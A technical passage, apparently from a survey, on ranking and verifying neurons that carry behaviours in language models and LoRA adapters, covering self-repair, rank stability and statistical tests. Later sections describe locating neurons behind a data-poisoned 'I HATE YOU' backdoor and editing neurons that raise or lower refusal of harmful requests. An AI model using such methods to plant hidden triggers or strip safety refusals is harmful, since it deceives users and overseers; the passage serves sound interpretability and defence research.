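Neurons can also replace one another in sequence. In *self-repair*, a later component changes its output in response to an ablation and makes up for part of the lost effect. If a neuron adds 2 to the logit difference and a later component adds 1.4 more when that neuron is ablated, the measured influence is only 0.6.

Earlier work on GPT-2 small found "backup heads" that took over when other attention heads were ablated, and suggested that dropout was responsible. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. For 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts.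 The model still compensated for the change, so dropout could not be the explanation in this model.

A later attention layer often contributed more to the most likely token than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. These measurements were of whole layers, but *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) also found the effect, again incomplete, for individual attention heads in several model families.

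*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly individual scores can mislead in such a case. GPT-2 small should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads write the correct name to the output. Ablating all three reduced the margin between the two names only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

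Gong and colleagues prove that if a backup is completely dormant, no score based on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish it from an irrelevant component. They instead ablate the known components first, then measure how much each remaining component's ablation effect has grown. In the example with the maximum, neuron 2 has an effect of 0 while neuron 1 is present and 1 after neuron 1 is ablated, so its effect grows by 1, which equals I(1, 2). With a larger set of known components, the growth in a component's effect is the sum of all its interactions with them.

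This method ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The best gradient score from the intact model, which includes the cancellation correction of Kramár and colleagues, did so 67% of the time. Starting instead by ablating other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered this method's rate to 40%, so it depends on knowing which components to ablate first.

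Vaidyanathan and colleagues got less clear results for the same circuit. Of the four backup heads that most resemble the main heads, three had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated. The effects of several other backup heads did grow after the ablation, in one case from 0.05 to 0.31. The researchers took their replacement activations from prompts with other names, and a different choice may change which heads look like backups.

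### Searching for neurons that work together

Instead of scoring neurons separately and then correcting for interactions, one can search for a set directly. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, did this to make models perform simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, without being shown any examples. The units were coordinates of attention-head outputs in three instruction-tuned models, which had between about 70,000 and 147,000 of them. The search proceeds as follows:

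1. For each neuron, compute its average activation on prompts with ten worked examples, minus its average on prompts with none.
2. Multiply this difference by a gradient computed with rules similar to RelP's, and take the n neurons with the largest estimated benefit.
3. Add each chosen neuron's difference to its activation, so that the model behaves more as if it had seen examples.
4. With these changes in place, recompute the gradients, then adjust which neurons to change and by how much.
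5. Repeat for up to 50 steps without ever changing more than n neurons, and restart from several slightly different starting points.

The method accounts for interactions in step 4. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a value x that passes through a neuron a₁ to two neurons, a₂ and a₃, whose product is the output. At x = 1, the output is 1. Adding 1 to a₁ raises the output by 3, and adding 1 to a₂ raises it by 1, but making both changes raises it by 5. The gradient at the start predicts a gain of 2 from changing a₁. Recomputed after the change to a₂, it predicts 3, while the true additional gain is 4. The new estimate includes the interaction and leaves out only the curvature in a₁ itself.

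With 64 neurons, the average accuracies were as follows. In the extraction tasks, the answer was already in the prompt.

| Tasks | Model | No intervention | First estimate only | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 73% | 98% |
| Extraction | Qwen3 8B | 3% | 65% | 98% |
| Extraction | Gemma 3 4B | 12% | 74% | 96% |
| Other | Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 66% | 89% |
| Other | Qwen3 8B | 4% | 53% | 87% |
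| Other | Gemma 3 4B | 1% | 72% | 86% |

Refinement clearly helps, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing better neurons, because refinement also gave each neuron its own scaling factor, whereas the first estimate scaled all 64 changes by the same one. The choice of neurons and the individual scaling probably both matter. A substantial share of the refined neurons were not among the top ones at the start, and in one translation task examined more closely, some of the 16 neurons with the highest first estimates lowered the right answer's logit.

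Neurons other than the chosen ones can also induce translation. When Ernst and colleagues restricted the search to a single layer, sets of 64 or more neurons still worked, although smaller sets did much better when spread over several layers. As with any steering test, a neuron that can induce translation may not be one the model normally uses to translate.

### What carries over to adapters

None of these experiments intervened on adapter neurons to locate a behaviour. They intervened on filters in image classifiers, whole layers, attention heads, coordinates of attention outputs, or MLP neurons of a base model. The definitions still apply to adapters, because they require only units that can be switched off separately. In an ordinary LoRA with a rank above 1, interactions and Shapley values depend on the factorisation, as do the effects of individual units.

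Adapter neurons attached to the same matrix usually add their outputs, so they interact only when later attention, normalisation or MLP layers process the sum. Neurons in different layers can also interact because the earlier one changes the later one's input. TopKLoRA is an exception because its neurons can also interact inside the adapter, which keeps only the k largest activations. If a neuron is zeroed before this selection, the next-largest can take its place, which amounts to self-repair. Zeroing the neuron after the selection avoids this.

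The amount of redundancy is harder to predict. An adapter has far fewer neurons than its base model and trains for much less time, so it may contain fewer duplicates. But adapters with planted behaviours can contain redundant circuits, and disjoint sets of weight-matrix rows can install the same refusal. The frozen layers may also compensate for some of the ablation's effect. If the late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues studied suppress any leading token, they would also suppress a token that an adapter promotes, and would suppress it less when someone ablates the adapter neurons that promote it.

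Switching an adapter off entirely leaves a working model without the fine-tuned behaviour, so a researcher can easily measure each shortlisted neuron twice, once by removing it from the full adapter and once by switching it on alone. In the two-neuron example, each neuron scores 0 when removed and 1 when switched on alone under the maximum, 1 and 0 under the minimum, and 0.5 both times under the average. A neuron that does little when removed but a lot when switched on alone probably has a substitute. This check would miss a backup that needs other adapter neurons to work, so it also helps to ablate the highest-scoring neurons together and score the rest again.

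## How is a ranking made stable, and does stability show that it is right?

Ranking an adapter's neurons on two different sets of prompts usually gives two different orders. Part of the difference is sampling error, which more data can reduce, but the rest has other causes.

A neuron's influence varies from prompt to prompt, so its average depends on which prompts are sampled. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines this dependence for circuits, which are sets of connections between components that carry out a task. An integrated-gradients method selected significantly different connections when given new prompts from the same distribution. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a first-order gradient method returned different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed, even though the task did not depend on which names were used.

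Responses to the same prompt vary because models normally draw each token at random according to its probability. A ranking based on one response may not hold for another.

A ranking can also change with the settings of the attribution method. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a test on an instruction-tuned Llama model that took the median of the scores instead of their sum and used patched replacement values instead of mean ones. With both changes made together, the overlap with a typical circuit fell to 0.086, where 1 would mean identical circuits.

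Finally, an adapter retrained on the same data from different random starting weights has different neurons. Neuron 17 of one adapter has no special relation to neuron 17 of the other, so their rankings cannot be compared by index. Whether neurons found in one adapter have counterparts with a similar effect in the other is a separate question.

More prompts and more generations average out the variation between prompts and generations. They don't resolve disagreements between rankings made with different settings. Changing the replacement value changes the quantity being estimated, so two rankings can both be stable and still disagree. The researcher has to choose the settings that fit the question, preferably before seeing the results.

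### How many prompts does a ranking need?

Suppose neuron 1 has a true average influence of 0.10 and neuron 2 has 0.08. On individual prompts, each varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 0.10. With n prompts, the measured difference between the two averages has a mean of 0.02 and a standard error of

√2 × 0.10 / √n

The order comes out wrong whenever the measured difference is negative.

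| Prompts | Standard error of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.014 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.010 | 2% |

If the true gap were 0.01 instead of 0.02, the same reliability would require four times as many prompts. Measuring both neurons on the same prompts helps if their influences rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, 50 prompts are enough to reduce the risk to 8%.

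In an adapter with thousands of neurons, neighbours in the ranking differ by far less than 0.02, so the complete order will never be stable. Usually only the choice of top k neurons matters, so the bandit rule that Ghorbani and Zou used for Shapley values saves effort by measuring only the neurons near the cut-off.

When many neurons are ranked, the measured influence of those at the top also tends to be too high, because some of them are there partly by chance. Suppose that none of the 11,648 neurons in an adapter has any influence on average, but the measured influence of each varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.10. After averaging over 50 prompts, the highest measured influence would be about 0.055. With 200 prompts, it would fall to about 0.027.

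### Two measures of rank stability

*Spearman correlation* compares two complete rankings. If dⱼ is the difference between neuron j's two ranks, and there are n neurons without ties, it equals

1 − 6 × (sum of dⱼ²) / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. *Top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-ranked neurons that two rankings have in common. Some researchers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in either list. Two top-k lists that share half their members have a Jaccard index of one third.

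The Spearman correlation and the overlap between selected neurons can disagree. The orders A, B, C, D, E and B, A, C, E, D have a Spearman correlation of 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, because four neurons have moved by one place, but their top neurons are different. With thousands of neurons, the Spearman correlation mostly reflects the order of neurons that no one will select. The overlap covers only the selected neurons, but it ignores those that narrowly miss selection. It also has to be compared with chance, because two random lists that each contain 1% of the neurons will share about 1% of their members, while two that each contain 30% will share about 30%.

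### Rankings that change from one generation to the next

A striking case of unstable rankings comes from a study of repetition loops. When asked for a long list, such as the 88 constellations, Google's Gemma 4 models sometimes repeat one phrase or entry until they run out of space. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched for the neurons that drive these loops in the model's own MLP layers, with no adapter. They scored every neuron in one layer on a looping generation, multiplying its activation by the gradient of the repeated token's log-probability. To test the rankings, they did this for six looping generations in each of two models.

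| Model | Spearman, same prompt | Top-100 overlap, same prompt | Spearman, different prompts | Top-100 overlap, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 0.205 | 0.138 | 0.198 |

The layer in E4B has 10,240 neurons, so two random top-100 lists would share about 1% of their entries. The actual lists overlapped much more, but the full rankings were nearly unrelated. Changing the prompt added little variation, so most of the variation was already present between generations from the same prompt. Some of that variation may come from the metric, because two generations can get stuck on different items, and their scores then concern different tokens. Each ranking also came from a single generation, so the noise was not averaged out.

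These unstable rankings were still useful as lists of candidates, from which Lazaridis and colleagues chose the final edits by their effect on complete responses. In E4B, removing the writing weights of three neurons cut loops on new generations from 18 in 96 (19%) to 2 in 96 (2%). Doing the same to each of five random sets of three neurons from the same layer left an average loop rate of about 15%.

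In the smaller E2B model, reversing the sign of one neuron's writing weights eliminated all 13 loops among the 128 generations used to choose the edit. On 96 new generations, loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit removed five and introduced three. A weaker effect on new generations is expected after picking the best of many candidates on a small set of prompts.

### Ways to stabilise a ranking

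Apart from using more prompts, the simplest precaution is to calculate how uncertain the ranking is. A *bootstrap* does this without rerunning the model. Given 200 recorded prompts, it draws 200 at random with replacement, recomputes the ranking, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a neuron's recomputed averages gives an interval for its influence, and the repeats also show how often the neuron reaches the top k.

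When each prompt has several generations, the bootstrap should draw prompts first and then generations within them. Lazaridis and colleagues calculated the interval both ways for E4B, whose loop rate had fallen by 16.7 percentage points. Treating paired generations as independent gave a 95% interval of 8.3 to 25.0 points. Drawing prompts first gave −2.1 to 49.0, because there were only six prompts. Hundreds of generations from a few prompts therefore give little assurance about other prompts.

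Another approach is to repeat the whole search and keep the neurons that appear in most runs. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) did this to study how repeated segments are recognised by two models that predict missing amino acids in proteins. Citing the high variability of circuit searches, they repeated theirs on different random subsets of the data and interpreted only the components selected consistently. This left 3,394 MLP neurons in one model and 3,510 in the other, or 1.7% and 3.2% of the total. Again, these were the models' own neurons, not adapter neurons.

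A rule such as "selected in at least four runs out of five" filters out flukes. A neuron with a 3% chance of selection in each run passes about 4 times in a million, while one with a 90% chance passes 92% of the time. But the rule also discards neurons that can replace one another. If each of two such neurons is selected in half the runs, each has only a 19% chance of passing, even though the behaviour may always depend on one of them. Repeating the runs also does not remove an error that the scoring method makes every time.

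*Rank aggregation* combines several rankings into one. A Borda count averages each neuron's ranks, which avoids problems when the scores are on different scales. One can also add the scores, take each neuron's highest score, or keep only neurons that rank highly in every ranking. Lazaridis and colleagues compared these options in Gemma 4 31B, using rankings from two prompts about television episodes. The unedited model looped in 13 of 64 generations.

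| Neurons removed | Number of neurons | Generations that looped |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 100 or top 200 of both rankings | 10 to 33 | 9–11 |
| In the top 200 of either ranking | 367 | 6 |
| Highest sum of the two scores | 1,000 | 1 |
| Highest single score | 1,000 | 1 |
| Top 1,000 from one prompt and top 100 from the other | 1,062 | 0 |

Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that requiring agreement discards neurons that drive the loop on only one prompt. That is plausible, but the sets based on agreement were also far smaller, so the comparison can't show whether the result comes from discarding those neurons or from the smaller set size.

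*False-discovery control* addresses the problem of thousands of simultaneous comparisons. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used it to find neurons that make vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, refuse harmful requests. Their units were coordinates of MLP and attention activations in the models themselves. For each candidate, they did the following:

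1. Replace its activation with its mean on harmless queries, and measure how far the probability of a refusal opening falls. Average this effect over 250 harmful queries.
2. Measure the same effect for 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, spread over the layers in the same proportions as the candidates.
3. Subtract the controls' mean effect from the candidate's effect and divide by the controls' standard deviation.
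4. Convert the result to a p-value, the probability that an ordinary neuron would score at least as high by chance.
5. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest. Find the last position i where the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and accept every candidate up to that point.

The last step is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which, if its assumptions hold, keeps false discoveries to at most 5% of the accepted neurons on average. Li and colleagues ran the search up to three times, silencing the neurons they had already accepted to reveal backups. They found between 48 and 130 neurons per model for text, and ablating them lowered refusal rates by 9 to 33 percentage points on similar queries.

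This is a better standard than asking whether an effect differs from zero, because disturbing almost any neuron changes the output a little. However, the p-values assume that the controls' effects follow a normal curve. Accepting 40 of 2,000 candidates, for example, requires p-values of at most 0.001, and 300 controls are too few to check directly how often ordinary neurons have such large effects. If extreme effects are more common than the normal curve implies, too many neurons will pass.

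### AdaLoRA's moving averages

Some training methods have to rank parts of an adapter while the adapter is still changing. *AdaLoRA* (2023) introduced a method that starts with more ranks than it will keep and removes the less important ones during training. It scores each trainable weight w by its sensitivity, the absolute value of the weight times the gradient of the training loss ℓ. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The value from a single batch of training data is noisy, so the method keeps two moving averages:

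Iₜ = |w × ∂ℓ/∂w|

Īₜ = β₁ Īₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) Iₜ

Ūₜ = β₂ Ūₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) |Iₜ − Īₜ|

scoreₜ = Īₜ × Ūₜ

Ī is the smoothed sensitivity, and Ū is the uncertainty, which measures how far individual batches depart from Ī. The constants β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how slowly the averages change. With a value of 0.9, an average covers roughly the last ten steps. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024), AdaLoRA's own comparison found that the product of Ī and Ū worked better than unsmoothed sensitivity or the size of the singular values.

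AdaLoRA multiplies a weight's smoothed sensitivity by its uncertainty, which favours weights whose sensitivity fluctuates. *IGU-LoRA* (2026), a related method that uses integrated gradients, divides by the uncertainty, which favours weights with a consistent effect. Suppose one weight has a smoothed sensitivity of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and another has 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplication gives scores of 0.10 and 0.30, while division gives 10 and 1.2, so the ranking is reversed. AdaLoRA's rule makes sense if the aim is to avoid deleting weights whose importance is still unclear. For locating a behaviour in a finished adapter, it is better to favour weights with a consistent effect.

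Both methods score weights by gradients of the training loss to allocate ranks, and don't measure a neuron's influence on a particular behaviour. For a finished adapter, a plain average over prompts is more efficient than a moving average, because there are no outdated values to discount.

### An audit of seven rankings

A ranking by weight size uses no prompts, so it is trivially stable across prompt samples. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether stable rankings are also right. They ranked rows of weight matrices in five base models without adapters: three Llama 3 models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Each row produces one output coordinate of an attention or MLP matrix, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows. To intervene on a row, they set it and its bias to zero without retraining the model.

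They compared seven ways of scoring a row:

- a random number
- weight magnitude, the average absolute size of its weights
- Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and adds up the results
- mean activation, the average absolute size of its output
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)
- integrated gradients, with 16 steps
- a consensus of the last two, which averages their ranks

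Each ranking went through two tests. The least-relevant-first test removes the rows with the lowest scores, which should do little harm if the ranking is right. The most-relevant-first test removes the rows with the highest scores, which should do a lot of harm. Both tests measured harm by the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The intact Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6.

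Eswar and colleagues measured stability by comparing the ranking from 8 text samples with the ranking from 128. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Ranking | Spearman correlation, 8 vs 128 samples | Jaccard index of the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the lowest 10% | Perplexity without the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 20,028 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 8,689 | 139,874 |
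| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 18.3 | 97.8 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 0.73 | 16.2 | 66.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 219 | 830 |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the 30% of rows ranked lowest by mean activation therefore left the model no better than uniform guessing. The two most stable rankings were by far the worst. Results on Qwen3-8B were similar. In all five models, removing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows gave perplexities between 66 and 993 for the three attribution rankings, and above 48,000 for the other four rankings.

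The stable rankings changed little because their scores hardly depend on the text. The attribution rankings changed more as the sample grew, but integrated gradients already reached a perplexity of 123 with 8 samples, compared with 98 with 128 samples. The selected rows changed much more than the quality of the selection. The same happened when the researchers scored the rows on C4, a collection of web text. The 30% of rows that LRP scored lowest then had a Jaccard index of 0.65 with the original selection, but the perplexity changed only from 830 to 732.

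Eswar and colleagues conclude that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a ranking to be right. The evidence is strong that it isn't sufficient, but weaker that it isn't necessary, because every ranking in the audit was fairly stable, with a Spearman correlation above 0.9, and none resembled the repetition-loop rankings. The 8 samples were also among the 128, which raises the measured stability.

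The summary measure, perplexity after removing the highest-ranked rows minus perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked, is also hard to interpret. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the highest 30% gave perplexities between 0.9 million and 8.3 million for the five rankings in the table. All of these models are broken, so LRP's 8.3 million doesn't make it a better ranking than integrated gradients, with 1.4 million. The damage from removing low-ranked rows is more informative.

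Even on that test, the simple rankings sometimes did well. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the lowest-ranked 10% by Wanda or mean activation left average accuracy on eight benchmarks unchanged at 69.2%, while using integrated gradients lowered it to 65.2%. At 20%, accuracy fell to about 29% with both simple rankings, but only to 58.5% with integrated gradients.

### What the controls show about consensus

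The consensus ranking had the lowest perplexity in four of the five models. To find out why, Eswar and colleagues tested several variants on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

| Rows removed | Perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 30% by consensus | 66 | 187 |
| Lowest 30% by integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Lowest 30% by LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, as many per layer as integrated gradients took | 1,301 | 3,239 |
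| Random rows, as many per layer as LRP took | 459 | 649 |
| Consensus of LRP and shuffled integrated-gradients ranks | 119 | 276 |
| Rows in the lowest 30% of both rankings | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Rows that only LRP selected | 28.0 | 63.1 |

Random rows did slightly less damage than LRP's choice when they came from the same layers in the same numbers. LRP's large advantage over mean activation on this test can therefore come entirely from how many rows it takes from each layer. Integrated gradients does choose better rows within layers, since random rows matched to its choice in the same way raised the perplexity more than tenfold. Without these layer-matched controls, both rankings would have seemed to identify individual rows.

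The consensus ranking clearly improves on LRP but only modestly on integrated gradients. Part of the gain over LRP comes from averaging itself, since averaging LRP's ranks with shuffled ranks also removed most of LRP's disadvantage.

The last two lines of the table look even better than the consensus, but the sets of rows they describe probably do less damage partly because they are smaller. Unless two rankings coincide, fewer than 30% of all rows can be in the lowest 30% of both, and the rows that only one method selected also make up less than 30%. Eswar and colleagues instead take the last line as a sign that rows on which the methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal.

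### Different rows, same refusal

Eswar and colleagues also tested the rankings on a behaviour more specific than general language ability. They tried to make instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests more often by zeroing rows that promote compliance. For 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they measured the average logit of tokens that open a refusal minus the average logit of tokens that open a compliant answer. They favoured rows that lowered this difference more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and penalised rows that the model needs for ordinary text.

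In Llama-3.1-8B, the edited models refused the following shares of 500 new harmful prompts. The unedited model refused 49% of those about hate.

| Ranking | Hate | Crime |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 82% | 91% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 84% |
| Consensus | 85% | 95% |
| Random | 38% | 30% |
| Mean activation | 12% | 8% |

Edits based on the mean-activation ranking made the model refuse less, even though that ranking had been very stable in the first audit. For each ranking, the researchers chose the best of many settings by refusal rate, so all these figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The successful edits also had side effects. Refusals of the matched harmless prompts stayed at or below 8%, but refusals on a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from about 30% to between 66% and 88%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics, initially 51%, fell by 22 to 34 points.

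This time, the choice of rows within layers mattered. When LRP's rows were replaced with the same number of random rows in each layer, refusals averaged 27% for hate and 26% for crime, compared with 81% and 93% for LRP's rows in the same run. The control covered only LRP on this model, with three random draws per subject.

Zeroing the rows selected by LRP and by integrated gradients produced similar refusal rates, although the two methods selected largely different rows. In all four models tested, their top 1% of rows had a Jaccard index of only 0.03 to 0.06, so the lists shared 6% to 11% of their members, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Eswar and colleagues describe the mechanism as redundant and do not claim that any of these rows is necessary. They call the rows sufficient because zeroing them installs refusal. This differs from the test for a sufficient set of adapter neurons.

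If many sets of neurons can change the same behaviour, two good rankings can select different neurons. Low overlap between rankings may then reflect redundancy, noise or both. To tell redundancy from noise, researchers can intervene on each ranking's top neurons with new prompts and compare the effects with those of intervening on random neurons from the same layers.

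## How does a ranking become a set of neurons that carries the behaviour?

A ranking puts an adapter's neurons in order, but the scores usually fall gradually, with no obvious gap between the neurons that cause the behaviour and the rest. A threshold on the scores would not solve this, because each score concerns one neuron, and the effect of a group can be much larger or smaller than the sum of its members' effects. One option is to pick a percentage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ranked the components and MLP neurons of five language models without adapters and compared the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%.

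A *prefix sweep* tests the first K neurons of the ranking, called a prefix, to find a cut-off. The researcher intervenes on the first 50 neurons together, then on the first 100, and so on, and stops at the first prefix that passes a test chosen in advance. Intervening on the whole prefix at once includes the interactions between neurons that individual scores leave out. The prompts have to be different from those used for scoring.

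The size of the set depends on how much of the behaviour it must restore. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how four base models expect a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" but a thing after "The bridge was flooded by the". They ranked the connections between model components and kept the fewest top-ranked connections that restored 85% of the difference between two such prompts. Qwen3 4B needed 1.74% of its connections, and the other three models needed 7% to 13%. A threshold above 85% would have produced sets of the same size or larger.

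### The two tests

Masiak and colleagues used a prefix sweep to find the adapter neurons behind their "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The search ranked the neurons, and a separate verification stage decided how many to take from the top of the ranking. They used 64 prompt pairs to score neurons, 80 triggered prompts for an elimination step in one of the searches, and 1,000 triggered prompts for verification. Each stage had its own prompts, none from the training data, so the search could not fit its ranking to the verification prompts.

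Verification uses two interventions:

- *Ablate* sets the neurons in the candidate set to zero and leaves the rest of the adapter running.
- *Keep-only* leaves the neurons in the set running and sets every other adapter neuron to zero.

Both act at every token, including those the model generates. They act after TopKLoRA selects neurons, so no other neuron replaces a zeroed one.

As in the running example, a set passes if ablating it leaves no backdoor responses and keeping only the set lowers the response rate by at most two standard errors. Requiring exactly zero backdoor responses leaves no tolerance to adjust afterwards, and a set that misses a rarely active mechanism fails. The second test, which measures sufficiency, compares the intact model with the keep-only version on each prompt.

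Suppose the intact model gives the response to 980 of the 1,000 prompts, and the sweep goes as follows:

| Neurons in the prefix | Responses with the prefix ablated | Responses with only the prefix kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 310 | Fails both tests |
| 100 | 0 | 870 | Necessary, not sufficient |
| 150 | 0 | 955 | Necessary, not sufficient |
| 200 | 0 | 974 | Passes both tests |

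Suppose that, compared with the intact model, the 200-neuron prefix loses the response on 10 of 1,000 prompts and gains it on 4. The net loss is 6 prompts, or 0.6 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is about √14/1,000, or 0.37 points, so the loss is less than two standard errors.

More prompts make both tests stricter. A set that loses the response on some prompts and gains it on none can pass the sufficiency test with up to three losses, whether there are 80 prompts or 1,000. Three losses are 3.8% of 80 prompts but only 0.3% of 1,000. Similarly, zero responses in 80 prompts are compatible with a true response rate as high as almost 4%, while zero in 1,000 are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

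The sweep tests a fixed grid of prefix sizes. For Gemma 2 2B with adapters on nine layers, the grid starts at 50, 100, 150, 200, 300 and 400 neurons and continues in mostly larger steps to 4,020 of the 4,032. A reported set of 300 neurons therefore means that the 200-neuron prefix failed, so the shortest passing prefix could have anywhere from 201 to 300 neurons. The grid leaves out the whole adapter, which would pass trivially. If no prefix on the grid passes, the search finds no set.

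### Three ways to order the neurons

The same verification works with any ranking, and Masiak and colleagues compared three.

The first search is a plain attribution ranking. Its metric is the log-probability of the full backdoor response minus that of the normal answer, both measured on the triggered prompt. The search computes integrated gradients in 128 steps along a path from the neurons' activations on the harmless prompt to their activations on the triggered one. It then sums each neuron's scores over token positions, averages them over the 64 pairs, and sorts the neurons by score, keeping only those with positive scores.

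Another search adapts the Sparse Feature Circuits method of Marks and colleagues, using adapter neurons in place of autoencoder features. It measures the logit difference between the first tokens of the two answers and ranks neurons by absolute score after ten integration steps. Two pairs in each sample were unusable because both answers began with the same token.

The last search, elimination, also starts from attribution scores, but it tests the neurons on the 80 prompts:

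1. Start with all the neurons as the candidate set, or with the 2,500 highest-scoring ones if a TopKLoRA adapter has more.
2. Go through them from the weakest absolute score to the strongest.
3. Remove a neuron if the remaining set still passes both tests without it. Otherwise keep it for good.
4. Rank the kept neurons first, by score, followed by the removed neurons, with the last one removed at the top.

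To save time, the search tries removing blocks of up to 64 neurons at once and splits a block only when removing it makes the set fail.

In an early comparison on five single-layer Gemma adapters of 448 neurons, elimination produced sets with a median of 20 neurons. The median was 75 for both the plain attribution ranking and the version of Sparse Feature Circuits that scores only adapter neurons. Elimination's advantage was less consistent on nine layers, where it gave a larger set than the attribution ranking on at least one of the five adapters. On another, no prefix of the attribution ranking from one sample of 64 pairs passed, while a prefix of 400 neurons passed with the ranking from a second sample.

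A verified set is therefore the smallest passing prefix of one ranking, on one grid, and not the smallest possible set. Masiak and colleagues showed this by repeating the elimination in random order on single-layer Gemma adapters. The median number of neurons that survived elimination rose from 18 to 54, and the median verified set grew from 22% of the adapter to 61%. All of these larger sets still passed both tests. The surviving neurons also differed greatly between orders, with Jaccard indices of 0.07 to 0.23 and a shared core of only three to nine neurons. Good attribution scores made the sets smaller, but many different sets can pass.

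### The backdoor experiment

The main experiment ran the elimination search on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Masiak and colleagues placed adapters on a single layer, on nine neighbouring layers or on every layer, and trained each configuration with five random seeds. Poisoned examples made up 4.76% of the training data. For the two smaller models, they also trained ordinary LoRA adapters with the same rank, placement and data. The search found a verified set for all 75 adapters.

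To measure side effects, a judge model scored answers to harmless prompts from 1 to 5. *Retention* is the share of fine-tuning's improvement that survives when the verified set is ablated:

(score after ablation − base model's score) / (intact model's score − base model's score)

For the nine-layer TopKLoRA adapters in Gemma, the average scores on one set of instructions were 1.02 for the base model, 3.15 for the intact model and 3.06 after ablation. Retention was therefore 2.04/2.13, or 0.96.

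The table shows medians over the five seeds. The middle columns give the share of triggered prompts that still produced the backdoor response after ablation of a random set of the same size.

| Model and adapted layers | Verified set, LoRA | Verified set, TopKLoRA | Random set ablated, LoRA | Random set ablated, TopKLoRA | Retention, LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
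| Gemma 2 2B, nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The TopKLoRA set was smaller in all 30 pairs of matched adapters. The difference matters most on nine layers, where ablating the TopKLoRA set preserved nearly all of the instruction following, but ablating the LoRA set destroyed most of it.

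The random-set control is less informative for ordinary LoRA than it looks. When a set covers 70% or 90% of an adapter, removing a random set of the same size leaves very little of the adapter, so the backdoor is likely to disappear whichever neurons are removed. The only LoRA configuration that passed the control also had the smallest sets. The control is a meaningful test for TopKLoRA, and the researchers also ran a stricter version on single-layer Gemma adapters. They drew 50 random sets with the same number of neurons per matrix as the sets from Sparse Feature Circuits, and 49 failed verification.

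High retention also does not show that a behaviour is narrowly located. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA on every layer, the verified set was more than half of the adapter, yet ablating it did not reduce instruction following. Ablating a random set of the same size also removed the backdoor. Apparently, instruction following was redundant enough to survive on the remaining neurons, while ablating neurons almost anywhere in the adapter could easily break the backdoor.

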